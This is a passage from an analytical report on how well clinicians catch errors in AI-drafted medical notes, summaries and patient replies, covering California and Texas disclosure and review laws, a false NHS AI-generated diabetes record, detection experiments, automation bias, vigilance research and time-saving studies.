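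In California, the drafted reply offering the woman with black stools a routine appointment must carry a warning that AI wrote it if the clinic sends it unread. If a nurse reads it first and doesn't notice that the urgency is wrong, the clinic can leave the warning out. The exemption gives clinics a reason to have someone read each message, but the patient loses a cue that might have made her question the advice. The committee's version would have kept the warning and still allowed the clinic to mention the review.

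AB 3030 sets no standard for how carefully the provider must read. The state's medical boards handle violations by physicians, and it's hard to see how a board could tell a careful reading from a quick click. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Analysis of New Requirements for Generative AI Use by Healthcare Entities*, though, developers may indirectly have to build features that help clinics comply.

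In Texas, review is a condition of using the software. The state's Senate Bill 1188 took effect on 1 September 2025. Texas Health and Safety Code's *Artificial Intelligence in Electronic Health Record* section, as it stood in 2026, lets practitioners use AI for diagnostic purposes, including recommendations on treatment, if:

1. they act within the scope of their licence;
2. no other law prohibits the particular use;
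3. they review all records created with AI in a manner consistent with medical records standards.

Texas physicians must tell patients that they use AI, and violations can bring penalties, according to *New AI disclosure requirements for physicians passed into Texas law*, advice from the medical liability insurer TMLT.

The bill introduced in the Texas Legislature was broader. It covered AI used for "diagnostic or other purposes" and would have required practitioners to review all the information to ensure its accuracy. The enacted text drops "other purposes" and refers to records standards. It covers an AI scribe that suggests a diagnosis, but it is less clear whether it covers one that only writes up the visit. That scribe's note is a record created with AI, but the doctor may not be using the software for a diagnostic purpose.

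Neither provision requires the developer to show that clinicians can catch its product's errors, and future laws may not either. Bar-Ilan University's *AI in Healthcare Needs More Than a Human in the Loop* describes a wave of state bills on AI in health care, some of which would require human review before an insurer denies coverage.

### A false diagnosis of diabetes

In 2025 a healthy London man in his mid-twenties received an invitation to a diabetic eye screening, although he had never had diabetes. At a routine blood test the next day, a nurse questioned the diagnosis, and the two of them went through his history and found a summary labelled "generated by Annie AI". Nolan (2025) reviewed his records and reported the case in Fortune, in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*.

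The man had been to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but the summary didn't mention it. It recorded chest pain and shortness of breath, attributed them to probable angina, and listed type 2 diabetes and several medications with doses. It gave the document's source as "Health Hospital" on "456 Care Road" in "Health City".

Dr Matthew Noble, speaking for the NHS, called the mistake a "one-off case of human error". He said a medical summariser at the practice had spotted it and begun to correct it, but was distracted and saved the original version. He also said that Anima, the supplier, only suggests codes and a summary, and that a human reviews every document before filing it. Anima did not answer Fortune's questions. Fortune saw the records, but Noble was its only source for what the summariser did.

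If his account is right, the reviewer noticed the error, as defenders of review hope, but the safeguard still failed because the software let someone save the uncorrected draft. Careful reading was not enough, because the safeguard also depended on the reviewer having an uninterrupted minute and on which version the system kept.

The case also shows how loosely people use the phrase "human in the loop". According to Fortune, tools in Annie's class require a clinician to review the output before it enters the record. Noble described the reviewer as a medical summariser, a job often done by administrative staff, and did not say whether the reviewer was a clinician. Anima had registered Annie as a Class I device. The company's page about Class I status describes an online triage system for patients and does not mention summarising hospital letters, though the product may have other documentation.

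The false record presumably led to the screening invitation. The patient was young, well and certain that he didn't have diabetes, and he saw a nurse the next day. But an NHS worker told Fortune that many elderly or less literate patients "may not even know there was an issue". Whoever is at fault, human error is only part of the explanation, because the software invented Health City, not the human summariser.

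Patients have caught other errors in notes that had already passed through a clinic. The Next Web described cases that Healthwatch England collected. In one, an AI scribe turned "null demyelination", a normal result, into demyelination, the nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis. Another note told a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. Healthwatch Kingston's *What do patients think about the use of AI scribes at appointments?* (2026) explains that the watchdog began its research because patients had complained of such errors. We can't tell from patient reports how common the errors are, and clinicians may have corrected many others before anyone else saw them.

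### The reply

Defenders of clinician review answer that somebody at the bedside has to be accountable. The London case supports them. When the record turned out to be false, a nurse could look at it with the patient and the practice had to explain itself, while the company stayed silent. Rattan (2025) makes the same point for Medical Protection in *Are humans the weakest link in clinical safety?* He questions the assumption that humans get things right, since diagnostic error is already a leading cause of harm, but holds that clinicians must still discuss uncertain outcomes and obtain consent, and cannot delegate those tasks to algorithms.

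This is a good reason to keep a named clinician, but she can be answerable for a patient's care without being responsible for catching the product's errors. A surgeon answers for an operation without inspecting how the manufacturer sterilised the instruments. Price (2017), in *Medical Malpractice and Black-Box Medicine*, suggested a narrower duty. He argued that providers are poorly suited to judge whether an opaque algorithm is accurate, but that the law can require them to check the developer's expertise and whether anyone independent has validated the product. Hospitals could do that more easily than a doctor at the end of a clinic. The approach suits software that makes recommendations better than it suits scribes, since the doctor who was in the room remains the best judge of what her patient said.

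The other reply is that few products can show they are safe without clinician review, which they would have to be if regulators gave review no credit. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?*, a 2026 article in BMJ Digital Health & AI, notes that AI systems alone can outperform humans using the same systems on complex medical reasoning tasks, but says that such studies don't reflect the breadth or depth of clinical practice. In the comparison for the Veterans Health Administration, humans did better than the AI scribes at writing notes.

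Hardian Health shows that a company can sometimes meet the higher standard. Its client Oxipit has a Class IIb certificate for software that reports normal chest X-rays on its own and removes them from the radiologist's list, while a person regularly audits a sample. Hardian also says that Skin Analytics' claims let clinicians rely directly on its output, and that this takes more evidence.

Oxipit's software reports on its own only the X-rays it classifies as normal and leaves the rest to a radiologist. An AI scribe has no similar set of easy cases, because any visit may include a drug name, a negation or a symptom mentioned in passing. Its maker would need evidence covering every kind of consultation for which it sells the product. Price expects humans to remain in the loop for a long time in many settings, so even on his view regulators still have to decide how much credit to give human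 review.

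## Whether reviewers catch the errors

Defenders and critics of clinician review disagree most sharply about what share of errors reviewers catch. Researchers can measure this by planting errors in drafts and counting the ones that clinicians correct, but few have done so for AI scribes. *From authoring to editing*, a proposal for training junior doctors to use these scribes, points out that published studies concentrate on time saved and workload and don't measure whether clinicians catch the mistakes. Most of the evidence comes from related tasks, such as answering patients' messages, editing discharge notes and weighing a program's diagnostic advice.

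### Four errors in eighteen replies

Biro and colleagues, from MedStar Health, Georgetown University and the Naval Research Laboratory, tested drafted portal replies and published the results in npj Digital Medicine in 2025. They recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 sites in one hospital system in the Baltimore–Washington area, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Each physician read 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, and edited the replies before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists:

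- a typing error in the name of a drug;
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination;
- a reply that overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot;
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and 15 missed the ketoacidosis, although the message described textbook signs of it. On average, a physician missed about two thirds of the four flawed drafts, and one physician corrected all four.

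These errors required different kinds of checking. A doctor can only spot outdated vaccine advice if she knows the current advice. To catch the clot and the ketoacidosis, she only had to think about the patient's description, which was on the screen, as she would have without a draft. Catching the wrong drug name took close reading, and a slightly wrong name evidently looks normal enough that most readers miss it.

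Between 35 and 45 per cent of the physicians sent each flawed draft unedited. Since at least 65 per cent missed each error, at least four of the 20 must have edited each draft and still left its error in place. This limits what companies can learn from the amount of editing when they monitor their products after release, because a doctor who only softens the greeting and adds a phone number also produces edits.

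In a survey afterwards, 90 per cent of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75 per cent believed the drafts were safe to use. Fourteen of the 18 drafts were sound, so this opinion had some basis. But 19 of the 20 physicians had just sent at least one reply containing an error, and most of them presumably didn't know it. Users' satisfaction with the software is therefore weak evidence of whether they catch its errors.

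The study tested few doctors and few errors. If seven of 20 doctors catch an error, the true share among similar doctors could plausibly be between 15 and 59 per cent. Recruiting more doctors would narrow that range, but the result would still rest on four errors, and another four might have been easier or harder to spot. The study also had no group answering the same messages without drafts, so we can't tell how many of these doctors would have missed the ketoacidosis on their own. A defender of drafting tools could fairly say that some would have.

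### Replies that stay close to the draft

An earlier experiment did compare drafted replies with unaided ones. *The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, The Lancet Digital Health, 2024) describes a simulation run in Boston in 2023. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, invented 100 short cases of cancer patients with a question about a symptom, and an oncologist edited the cases for realism. Six radiation oncologists each answered 26 of the messages in their own words, then edited GPT-4's replies until they considered them fit to send.

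The oncologists judged that a draft sent unedited would risk severe harm in 11 of 156 assessments (7.1 per cent) and death in one (0.6 per cent). Most of the harmful drafts got the urgency of the problem wrong or conveyed it badly, like the invented reply about black stools. These percentages count only the dangers that the oncologists noticed. Nobody had planted errors or listed them independently, so the study could not measure what share of errors the oncologists caught. The figures are also three years old, which makes them a dated estimate of what current software gets wrong.

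The oncologists' edits are more informative. The replies they wrote themselves averaged 34 words, GPT-4's drafts 169 and the edited drafts 160. The researchers sorted the content of every reply into ten categories, such as education, self-care advice and instructions to come in. The edited drafts contained a mix of content statistically indistinguishable from that of the original drafts but clearly different from that of the doctors' own replies. GPT-4's drafts were more likely than the doctors' own replies to include education and self-care advice, and less likely to tell the patient to come in, urgently or otherwise.

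The oncologists' edited replies followed the software's draft, even though each oncologist had already formed a view of every case in the first stage. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a sign of automation bias and anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. A doctor who sets out to improve the wording may end up adopting the software's assessment.

Some of the oncologists' movement towards the drafts may have been an improvement, with doctors including useful advice that they had no time to type themselves. The oncologists also agreed more with one another when they used drafts. Their agreement on clinical content, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.10 when they wrote alone and 0.52 with drafts. But consistency helps only when the draft is right, and the drafts were weakest on urgency, where mistakes are most dangerous for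 patients.

Since then hospitals have tried such drafts on real messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of generated replies from 2023 to 2025, most of them simulations. In the live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and nearly always edited the ones they used. This gives some support to review as a safeguard, because clinicians who can ignore a draft may discard the worst ones. But the researchers mostly measured edits and message length, and Biro's experiment with physicians showed that neither is enough to tell whether an error survived.

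Discharge notes show a weaker form of anchoring. Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, asked six emergency physicians in Seoul to write notes for 50 past cases by hand and later to edit software drafts for the same cases. On a measure of shared wording that runs from 0 to 1, the edited notes scored 0.83 against the drafts and 0.69 against the physicians' own notes. On a measure of meaning, the scores were closer, at 0.97 and 0.93. One physician stayed slightly closer to his or her own notes. Similar wording is unsurprising when the draft is already on the screen, and it is harmless if the draft is sound. The oncologists' results are stronger evidence of anchoring because the advice itself changed.

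### Wrong advice

The oldest evidence on how clinicians respond to faulty software comes from image reading. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each image came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Among very experienced readers the share fell less, from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

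Trials with language models have given less alarming results. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint, reports a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The 44 participating physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

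Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9 per cent on a rubric for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5 per cent of cases, and the second group did so in 76.1 per cent. Because the trial assigned physicians to the groups at random, it is good evidence that the flawed advice caused the drop, even among physicians trained to look for errors.

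The trial's averages seem to cover sound and flawed cases together, so they understate the effect of the errors in the flawed ones. If the errors did no damage in the three sound cases, physicians put the correct diagnosis first in about 62 per cent of the flawed cases, compared with the roughly 90 per cent they would have got right with sound advice. The 62 per cent probably overstates how well physicians resist flawed advice, because only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, and the rest could not have been misled by it. The trial had no group working without ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether flawed advice left physicians worse off than no advice.

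*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a later trial with 72 physicians and a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, that also had errors inserted into three of six cases. Warning cues raised scores by 7.6 points, which suggests that physicians without the cues had let through errors they could recognise.

The result that most favours review comes from Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They gave 46 physicians in dermatology, from 21 countries, 16 multiple-choice questions each. For each question, the physician first answered alone, then saw the answer of a language model that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. The physician judged whether each citation supported the model's answer and could change their own. The wrong answers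 were the model's own mistakes, not errors planted by the researchers. The model was wrong on about one in eight of the 192 questions for which they report three physicians' ratings.

Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent after they saw the model's answers. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved and one got worse. In 48 decisions, the physician had been right and the model was wrong, and physicians kept their answer in 31 of these (64.6 per cent).

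This supports the defenders' claim that clinicians use such software with some judgement, but that judgement depended heavily on the citations. When the physician saw no support for the model's wrong answer in the sources, she kept her own right answer in 23 of 25 decisions. When she judged that at least one source supported the wrong answer, she kept her own in only 8 of 23.

That pattern is relevant to the view that review counts when the clinician can check the basis for a recommendation. Checking worked very well when the sources didn't support the model's answer, and badly when they seemed to. The doctor in the pneumonia example, who had a genuine guideline recommending amoxicillin in front of her, would be in the situation where checking worked badly. The numbers are small, and the physicians rated the sources after seeing the model's answer. A physician already starting to doubt her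 own answer may have judged the source more favorably, so the citation may not have caused the change.

Physicians also rejected the model's correct answer in 61 of the 171 decisions where their own first answer had been wrong. A vendor would need to count these cases in its risk file too, because a reviewer who overrules a correct draft introduces an error.

The difference between the radiologists and the dermatologists is probably partly due to when they saw the model's answer. The dermatologists had to commit to their own answer first, whereas the radiologists judged each image with the model's suggestion already attached. Someone reviewing a drafted reply is more like the radiologists, because she sees the draft beside the message before she has decided what to say.

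### Invented content and omissions

The evidence on notes and summaries needs to be separated into false statements and omissions, because a reviewer can see a false statement on the page but has nothing to read when information is missing.

The best single result for review concerns invented content. Song and colleagues audited the 50 drafts in their Seoul experiment and found one invention, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. But with only one error and six readers, the true removal rate could be anywhere from a little over a third to nearly 100 per cent. The physicians had also written their own notes on the same cases in a session that ended an hour earlier, so they already knew what had been done for the patient.

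Review worked less well in a study of hospital summaries. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* compared summaries that physicians had written for the real record with summaries that a model had generated. Residents edited both, and senior doctors then rated the results. The edited AI versions were more complete, but the raters scored them about one point worse on a ten-point scale for invented content. Most of these faults were minor, and the raters attributed many of them to awkward phrasing and events in the wrong order. The residents had made over 20 per cent fewer edits to the AI versions, perhaps because they needed less work or read more smoothly.

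Evidence from speech recognition is also encouraging. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and other health care, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in dictated notes from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. If those are shares of notes, reviewers removed all such errors from about seven in every eight flawed notes. Defenders of clinician review have this kind of performance in mind, but software that transcribes a doctor's own sentences makes cruder mistakes than software that composes them.

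According to the same review, omissions may be harder to identify. In *CARE* (2026), a paper on a tool that flags likely errors in medical summaries, three clinicians read source documents alongside generated summaries and were told to highlight any important sentences that the summary had left out. Without the tool, they found 50.4 per cent of the omissions, with a confidence interval of 41 to 60 per cent. The cardiologist in the hypothetical case, unlike these clinicians, has not been told to look for gaps.

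Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, interpret Biro's results differently. They infer that people may not find omissions especially hard to catch, because the physicians in that experiment caught them at roughly the same rate as factual errors. That is a fair reading of the numbers, but the task was unusual. A patient's portal message is a few lines long, so a doctor can compare it with the reply in seconds. For a visit note, she must compare the draft with her memory or a long transcript. The similar rates also came from physicians who caught few errors of either kind.

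Omissions matter a great deal if they are as common as some audits suggest. Fox and colleagues report that omissions made up between 54 and 86.3 per cent of all errors in three human audits of scribes. *One note in three* (2026), their team's audit of three commercial scribes, found that omissions made up only 23.1 per cent of errors. But it found omissions in 15.4 per cent of notes, close to the 18 per cent in another study that also counted by note.

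Fox and colleagues tested whether a second model could find omissions and other errors in a note before the clinician reads it. They used 495 pairs of notes, each consisting of a sound note and a copy with one error. When the error was added or altered content, eight designs of checking model scored the flawed copy below the sound one in 79 to 94 per cent of pairs. When it was an omission, they did so in only 50 to 63 per cent, where 50 per cent is chance. Listing the facts in the transcript and then looking for each one in the note worked better, but the more sensitive version still flagged only 36.9 per cent of the notes with omissions. Automated checks are therefore currently weakest on omissions, which also give the clinician least to notice.

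Fox and colleagues also found that two of the three scribes wrote up physical examinations for consultations held by telephone. The doctor who made the call should recognise such an entry at once if she reads that part of the note, but no one appears to have measured how often doctors do.

### How far these figures carry over to clinics

Detection rates range from about a fifth among inexperienced radiologists to five sixths for the invented splint. The tasks differ so much that an average would mean little. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary by task, interface and accountability, and all three differ among these experiments.

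Doctors probably read more closely when they know researchers will examine their replies than they do at the end of an ordinary clinic, which would make measured detection rates higher than those in practice. The frequency of errors in the studies probably raises the rates too. Biro's team put errors in four of 18 drafts, Dratsch's in 12 of the last 40 suggestions, and the researchers in Pakistan in three of six cases. Errors in real drafts should be rarer, so vigilance decrement would probably lower detection further. Physicians in the Pakistani trial also had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case.

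Simulation can bias the measured detection rate in either direction. Mistakes in an experiment don't harm patients or put a doctor's licence at risk. If accountability makes doctors careful, as defenders argue, they should be less careful with invented patients, and would then catch more errors in practice than in experiments. Reviewers in experiments also don't know the patient, whereas a family doctor may remember that a particular child is diabetic, and can open the chart or telephone the parents. On the other hand, experiments leave out the interruptions and the queue of other messages, which could lower detection in practice.

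For the scribe's note, the lack of a real visit matters most, because a person reviewing a researcher's file has no memory of the visit to check it against. Experiments on portal replies and summaries therefore probably underestimate how well a doctor would catch an invented examination in her own patient's note. They are much weaker evidence of whether she would notice a missing symptom that the patient mentioned once, because she may have forgotten it too.

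Small samples make the detection rate imprecise but don't bias it. Because each experiment includes so few errors, the choice of errors matters as much as the number of doctors. Researchers tend to plant serious errors that have a clear correction. This makes scoring easy, but real drafts also contain vague or half-right statements, which a reviewer may have more trouble judging.

Testing reviewers on the software's own mistakes avoids that problem, but someone then has to decide what counts as a mistake. In *One note in three*, the share of suspected errors that the AI reviewers confirmed rose from 9.3 to 79.0 per cent when the researchers changed only the reviewers' instructions. Depending on the standard, between 28 and 97 per cent of the sampled notes contained a confirmed failure. A vendor that counted only glaring errors could report a high detection rate and a low error rate from the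 same notes. Planted errors are harder to manipulate this way, as long as someone other than the vendor chooses them.

We can put the measured rates into the formula from the defenders' argument about human error to calculate how flawed drafts could be and still be safer than unaided notes after review.

| Detection rate | Where it was measured | Error rate in drafts at which review only breaks even |
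|---|---|---|
| One third | Portal replies | 1.5 times the unaided rate |
| One half | Omissions from summaries | Twice the unaided rate |
| Five sixths | One invented procedure | Six times the unaided rate |

If doctors catch errors at the rate they did in Biro's experiment, review can compensate for drafts that contain up to 50% more errors than doctors' own replies. Nobody has measured how often doctors' own replies contain a serious error, so it is unknown whether the tools stay within this limit.

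In Seoul, three senior doctors, who didn't know which notes were which, scored the unedited drafts higher than the physicians' own notes for completeness and correctness. Editing made the drafts more concise but slightly lowered both scores, with correctness falling from 4.45 to 4.38 out of five. The raters agreed only modestly about correctness, and the drop disappeared when the researchers counted only each rater's first 50 cases, so it may not be real. The audit also found that the physicians' own notes left out the same items as the drafts in 21 of 36 comparisons, but it did not test whether physicians restored those items when editing the drafts.

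## What time pressure and rare errors do to review

Most of the detection experiments gave each doctor between six and fifty cases. Clinicians who use generative software every day read many more drafts than that, and probably only a few of those drafts contain anything dangerous. *Beyond human ears*, a journal article on the risks of AI scribes, cites one large health system where over 7,000 physicians used scribes in more than 2.5 million encounters within 14 months, or about 350 per physician. Detection rates from a short test may not apply to daily use, for reasons that psychologists studied long before generative software existed.

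### Long watches, rare targets and lost practice

Wartime radar operators missed more signals the longer they sat at their screens. In the classic demonstration of this effect, known as vigilance decrement, the Cambridge psychologist Norman Mackworth had observers watch a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps, one every second. Twelve times in each half-hour it made a double step, and the observer had to press a key. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he reported that observers missed about one double step in six during the first half-hour and about one in four after that, though the signals had not become fainter.

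Reviewing drafts differs from Mackworth's task because the clinician sets her own pace and the text stays on the screen. His result applies best to a doctor who works through forty drafted replies in one sitting, and less to one who reads a single note after each visit. Better models would lengthen the stretches in which the first doctor finds nothing wrong, but would not shorten the time she spends reviewing.

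People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, even without fatigue. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in simulated X-ray images of luggage. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the bags held one, 16 per cent when a tenth did, and 30 per cent when one bag in a hundred did. People who seldom find anything seem to stop looking sooner. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe found the same effect of rarity in experts in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013). Radiologists missed 12 per cent of cancers when half of the mammograms showed one, but 30 per cent when the researchers mixed the images into ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare.

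On this evidence, detection should fall as models improve, but not by enough to cancel the improvement. Among 1,000 bags, the volunteers would miss 16 tools if there were 100 and three if there were ten, so a tenfold drop in tools cuts the number missed about fivefold. Detection falls much less here than in the critics' invented case, where better software hardly helped. Searching a picture differs from reading prose, though, and a clinician may meet dangerous errors far less often than one time in a hundred. If one note in a thousand contains such an error, a physician who signs 350 notes in 14 months will meet one about every three years.

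Lisanne Bainbridge described a slower process in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an article about industrial plants. Designers automate what they can and leave a human operator to step in when the automation fails. An operator who no longer runs the plant by hand loses the skill she needs to step in, and the better the automation, the more she loses. If the same holds for generated text, doctors who stop composing notes and replies will gradually get worse at knowing what a good one contains. Unlike the effect of rarity, this loss would not reverse quickly if errors became common again.

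There is little direct evidence that reviewers of generated text lose skill. The University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients’ experiences* comes closest, saying that clinicians report not recognising their own notes or not remembering the patient at the next visit. This is a loss of memory more than of skill, but it also weakens review. The best argument for having doctors review a scribe's notes is that they remember the visit, and writing the notes themselves may have helped them remember it.

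### How rare the errors are at present

Errors in general are not yet rare. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports an automated check of 1,570 replies that software had drafted for clinicians at Stanford. The check flagged 350 of them, or 307 when it could also consult similar past messages and the clinicians' answers. A physician reviewed 100 of the drafts and found errors in 57, more than either version of the check had. The team chose the sample to include many flagged drafts, so 57 per cent is not the error rate for all 1,570. The team also defined errors broadly, counting replies that lacked empathy or were too short.

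British general practitioners also see errors in scribe notes. In *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, a survey from August 2025, 45 of the 141 who used a scribe reported that errors occurred often or always, and 20 reported errors with significant or critical implications. Doctors who report frequent errors are evidently reading the notes, which gives some support to review as a safeguard, but the survey doesn't measure how many errors they missed.

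It is therefore mainly the dangerous errors that are rare, and they appear among many trivial ones. Frequent small faults might keep reviewers alert, but they might also teach them that review means fixing the wording. Some of Biro's physicians edited drafts but left the errors in.

Drafts may also improve faster in the qualities that make them easy to accept than in accuracy. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026) compared drafts by Epic's tool with drafts by two models that the institution managed itself, using 51 messages. Clinicians rated the institution's models higher overall and thought their drafts would need less editing. The gains were larger in completeness and empathy than in correctness. Fifty-one messages are too few to establish a trend, but a more complete and empathetic reply with the same chance of a clinical mistake would be harder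 to review.

### The time to read and the time to write

Hospitals buy these tools largely to save time. A draft saves time only if the clinician can read, check and correct it faster than she could have written it herself. The more carefully she checks, the less time she saves, and past some point she loses time.

In *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, emergency physicians spent an average of 173 seconds per patient on documentation during the shift when they used a scribe and 254 seconds when they did not. Adjusted for the kind of patient and visit, the saving was 72.6 seconds per patient, or about 24 minutes over an eight-hour shift with 20 patients.

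Suppose one of these notes is 400 words long and comes from a ten-minute conversation, or about 1,500 words of transcript. Adults read ordinary prose at roughly 240 words a minute.

| Task | Per patient | For 20 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation without a scribe (measured) | 254 seconds | 85 minutes |
| Documentation with a scribe (measured) | 173 seconds | 58 minutes |
| Reading the note once | 100 seconds | 33 minutes |
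| Reading the note and the whole transcript | 475 seconds | 158 minutes |

Scribe users spend enough time to read the note once, with 73 seconds left to compare it with memory, correct it and add findings that nobody spoke aloud. That is tight but possible, so the time figures alone do not show that these physicians skip the reading. Reading the transcript as well takes almost twice as long as documenting without a scribe. Digital Trends' *UK health advocates warn AI transcription tools could put patients at risk* argues that having to double-check every transcript effectively defeats the purpose of the tools. The time figures support this for a full check, which is close to what the Australian regulator Ahpra expects when it asks practitioners to look at both documents.

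A sensible doctor would compromise by reading the note and checking only its drugs, doses and negations against the transcript. This could catch amiodarone written in place of amlodipine, but not something the note left out.

### Minutes saved in practice

*Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found that documentation took up 36.3 per cent of the time in simulated primary care visits without an AI scribe and 11.2 per cent with one. The visits with a scribe were not significantly shorter, though, perhaps partly because clinicians spent extra time reviewing and editing the note.

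Savings in real clinics are much smaller. The largest study here, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, JAMA, April 2026), followed 8,581 clinicians at five American academic health systems, 1,809 of whom received a scribe, and compared how each group's time changed. For every eight hours of scheduled patient care, clinicians with a scribe spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation (95 per cent confidence interval 13.7 to 18.3) and 13.4 fewer in the record system overall, reductions of about 10 and 3 per cent. Work outside scheduled hours did not change significantly. A doctor who sees 20 patients in those eight hours would save 48 seconds of documentation per patient.

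The researchers did not assign scribes at random, and at four of the five sites clinicians chose whether to have one, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the result. Two randomised trials from 2025 avoid that problem, though each covered a single site. According to Rotenstein and colleagues, one trial compared two scribe products with no scribe, and documentation time fell by 9.5 per cent with one product but showed no such fall with the other. In the second trial, clinicians with scribes spent less total time in the record system, but their work outside working hours did not fall after the researchers excluded outliers.

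A comparison group can change such figures a great deal. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes*, a rapid review, describes a study of 3,442 physicians whose time in notes fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per visit after they began using a scribe. Time in notes also fell among colleagues without a scribe, from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes, so the scribe users' extra saving was 12 seconds per visit.

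Critics of clinician review could read these small savings as a sign that checking takes up most of the time the software saves. Defenders could reply that clinicians evidently still have time to check. The JAMA study gives the defenders some support. Clinicians with a scribe still spent about two and a half hours on documentation for every eight hours of appointments, so they were clearly not signing everything at a glance. But the logs don't separate time spent reading drafts from time spent writing the parts the scribe doesn't cover, and only about 32 per cent of the clinicians used the scribe in at least half of their visits. Those frequent users saved more documentation time, 27.3 minutes.

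Rotenstein and colleagues suggest, but did not measure, that clinicians may spend some of the saved time checking documentation for accuracy or dealing with messages and test results. They found that clinicians with a scribe saw about half a visit more per week, although none of the five organisations required extra patients in return for a scribe. The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds* quotes a warning that health systems which justify the cost through more visits "risk squandering the benefits" of the time saved. The extra visits would also take time from review, and a manufacturer that lists review as a risk control has no say in how a hospital fills its clinics.

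The study's result for doctors in training is relevant to Bainbridge's argument. The 37 residents who received a scribe cut their documentation by 94 minutes per eight scheduled hours, far more than any other group. If doctors learn to judge notes by writing them, then this group, which had the least practice, lost more of it than the others. The sample is very small, and the researchers say the effect on learning is unknown.

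### Editing a drafted reply

Drafting portal replies can save less time because clinicians keep them short. The Boston oncologists' own replies averaged 34 words, which take 51 seconds to type at 40 words a minute. GPT-4's drafts averaged 169 words, which take 42 seconds to read. Reading a draft therefore uses most of the typing time it was supposed to save, even if the doctor changes nothing. She has to think about the patient's problem with or without a draft.

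*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) estimated the editing work on a larger scale. The researchers collected 146,000 patient messages and clinicians' replies from a rural American health system. They used most of these to train models and ran their tests on three sets of 100 to 300 messages. For each test message, a program compared a model's draft with a reply that a clinician had written without it. Content found only in the clinician's reply counted as an addition the clinician would have to make, and content found only in the draft counted as a deletion. The researchers combined the two into a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means no editing.

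The best models scored 0.25 and 0.26, which the researchers interpret as reducing clinicians' editing by about a quarter. The best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, covered 43 per cent of the content in clinicians' replies, but only 20 per cent of its own text matched theirs, so most of the editing would be deletion. Newer models may do better.

They are unlikely to get close to 1, however, because doctors don't agree with each other. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, the score was 0.24. So a heavily edited draft is not necessarily bad, because the second clinician may prefer to say something else.

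Some of the differences do matter for safety. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36 per cent of their replies, while small models without special instructions did so in 2 per cent. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, the university's article on the study, gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux and complained of constant nausea. The draft suggested that the medication might call for a change of diet. A physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant. A reviewer who checks only whether the draft's sentences are true could approve it even though it omits that question.

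The article's main claim is that physicians may spend longer editing drafts than they would writing the replies themselves. The study did not measure this, though the team plans to measure real editing time. The hospital network also did not allow the team's models on live messages, so none of the figures come from clinicians editing drafts for waiting patients. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, told Dartmouth that colleagues report saving about 25 per cent of their time on short messages, and that editing 75 per cent of a draft could take longer than starting afresh. He guesses that clinicians need to change less than 30 per cent of the content for the benefit to be substantial. Cutting edits by a quarter leaves about three quarters of the work, which is roughly the level at which he expects drafts to stop saving time.

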